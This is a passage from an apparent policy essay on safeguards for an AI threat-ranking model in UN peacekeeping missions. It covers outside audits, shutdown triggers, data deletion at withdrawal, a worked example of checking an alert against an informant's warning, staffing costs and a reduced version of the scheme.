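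Some corrections will be false. For example, a militia leader may want the mission to believe that his men have left. Staff should therefore add each correction beside the original entry, note how well they have checked it, and make sure it reaches every model that uses the entry.

Two existing UN bodies could carry out outside audits. OIOS has inspected how missions respond to attacks and also examines digital work, as in its *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026). The Joint Inspection Unit describes itself as the UN's "only system-wide, external independent oversight mechanism". OIOS knows missions better, but the Unit is more independent of the Secretariat, which runs them.

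Either body could take 50 alerts, 50 quiet places and every known attack the model missed, and trace each through the mission's log. The inspectors would need help from someone who can rerun the model, and they should interview the liaison assistants. They could publish the error rates without naming villages. Neither is known to have audited a model that assesses threats to civilians.

The head of the Joint Operations Centre should be able to switch the model off at once. The mission could agree beforehand on triggers for doing so, such as three times the usual number of alerts in a day, the exposure of a source, or three months in which the model did no better than the map. Someone outside the centre, such as the mission's chief of staff, would decide when to turn the model back on. This would make it harder for the centre to restart a faulty model just because its staff had come to depend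 on it.

Without the model, staff would go back to the map and the original reports, which they can do only if they have practised. The special committee already wants protection specialists involved in contingency planning and emergency drills, and one drill a year could have staff work for a day without the model.

### When the mission closes

The committee also asks for a withdrawal plan for every mission. Paragraph 114 covers the safety of personnel, regular drills and a clear chain of command, but not data. A data plan would list every copy of the mission's records, including those held by contingents, suppliers and individual staff, and who must archive or delete each one. It should also cover the models, because a language model trained on patrol reports may reproduce names from them.

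UN policy already covers archiving. The harder tasks are deleting copies held outside the archive before a base closes and telling sources how they can still reach someone. The mission should start where the people named in its reports face the greatest danger. Guterres wants missions to plan their exits early and update the plans regularly. An up-to-date list of copies would matter most if a government gave the mission only a few months to leave.

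### One alert, one informant and the national army

Suppose the model flags a village in an opposition area at 08:00 on Monday. A villager has told a liaison assistant that soldiers from a nearby army post will attack on Wednesday. Nobody else has confirmed this.

The duty officer first checks whether the model used the villager's report. If it did, the mission has only one source, and the chance of an attack is still about 14 percent, the average for the week's alerts. If it did not, the report is new evidence. Suppose informants give such warnings before 60 percent of real attacks and in 10 percent of cases when no attack is coming. In an average week, 2.4 of the 4 true alerts and 2.5 of the 25 false ones would then come with a warning. The chance of an attack would be 2.4 out of 4.9, or 49 percent. Counting the same report twice would therefore more than triple the estimate.

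Either figure is high enough to justify a patrol but not an operation against the army post. The contingent starts preparing vehicles while the duty officer tries to find a second source by noon. The liaison assistant phones contacts in several villages and asks about the road and the market, without mentioning soldiers. The human rights office checks whether its files link the unit to earlier attacks, and answers yes or no without naming witnesses. The duty officer writes "reported as soldiers" in the log because militiamen also wear uniforms.

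The liaison assistant also asks the villager how many people knew of the plan. If only five did, almost anything the mission tells the army could expose him, so staff should help him leave before they raise the matter with the government. If many knew, the head of mission can call a minister that afternoon, express concern about civilians across the district and ask what the army is doing to protect them. The call would leave out the village, the model's score and the day of the attack. It might persuade the government to restrain its troops, but it might prompt the soldiers to attack sooner, so the patrol should be ready before the call.

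The mission requests a patrol route through several villages, as it would for a routine visit. If officials don't acknowledge the request by Tuesday, the mission records this, and the head of mission presses the government again. The liaison assistant can warn the villagers directly so they can decide whether to leave, though fleeing is also dangerous.

If the patrol gets through and soldiers attack, the peacekeepers no longer depend on the model or the informant. Their mandate allows them to use force to protect the villagers, although a small patrol may not be able to do so. If there is no attack on Wednesday, the peacekeepers should record "patrol sent, no attack" rather than "false alarm", because the patrol may have deterred the soldiers or the villager may have been wrong about the day.

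### Objections

The most serious objection is that someone could die while an officer waits for a second source. The mission can reduce this risk by starting preparations before the review is finished and by setting a default. If the reviewer has not decided by the deadline, the patrol goes ahead, but a planned use of force does not. A 20-minute review would add little to the average reaction time of 2.8 days mentioned earlier, but it could still be fatal when attackers are an hour away. The officer on duty must therefore be able to send the patrol first and do the checks while it travels.

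Cost is harder to answer. Devex's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* describes agencies adopting AI partly because money is tight, and a tool that needs more staff would work against that aim. In the running example, reviewing 29 alerts would take just under ten hours a week. Recording reasons for the 19 that get no patrol would take about 40 minutes at two minutes each, and checking 30 summaries a day would add ten and a half hours a week. The total is 21 hours a week, about half a full-time post, before any training or community meetings. That cost is modest compared with a drone contract. But the work needs people who know the area and its languages, and a mission that has cut those posts can't replace them quickly.

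Critics could also say that these requirements would produce paperwork and change nothing. UNHCR, for example, registered the Rohingya without the full impact assessment that its own policy required. An assessment is effective only if work cannot go ahead without it, so access to SAGE should depend on the approval. Inspectors could also count how often an assessment led the UN to change or refuse a tool. If the count were still zero after several years, the assessment would probably be a formality, and the UN should redesign it or drop it.

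Finally, the host State may refuse to cooperate, and none of the ten steps can get a patrol past an army checkpoint. Consultation could even show a hostile government what to block. Publishing the model's purpose and error rates would at least address the complaint that the UN is spying with a secret tool, though openness has not reliably won permission before. If a government demands the scores for individual villages as a condition of its consent, the mission should do without the model, because sharing them could give possible attackers a list of the places it is watching.

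### A minimum version for a mission short of staff

To spare the mission much of the work, headquarters could write the impact assessment for a shared tool, test the model and negotiate the contract, and the inspectors could do the audit. The mission would add a page on local dangers, such as an army unit with a record of reprisals.

Some protections take almost no staff time. The mission can limit the tool to assessing places and block output about named people. It can prohibit any planned use of force that is based only on the model's output and one informant. The software can show the original report beside every summary, and the mission can give the head of the operations centre the power to switch the model off.

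The remaining hours should go to checks that could change a decision. With ten patrols and 29 alerts, the few strongest alerts would get a patrol anyway and the weakest would not. Checking only the 15 or so nearest the cut-off would take five hours a week. Another three and a half hours a week would cover checks on ten summaries a day, chosen at random but with extra from the languages in which the model does worst. With the 40 minutes for recording reasons, the total is about nine hours a week. The mission would catch fewer mistakes than under the full arrangement, especially among the lowest-ranked alerts.

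A mission needs to assign those nine hours of work to a named person, with a deputy to cover leave. The reviewer also needs to be able to reach someone in or near the villages concerned. A mission that can't provide this should not let a model rank threats. It could still use software to search and translate reports, with the originals attached, and could plan patrols from the map of recent incidents and what its staff hear from villagers.
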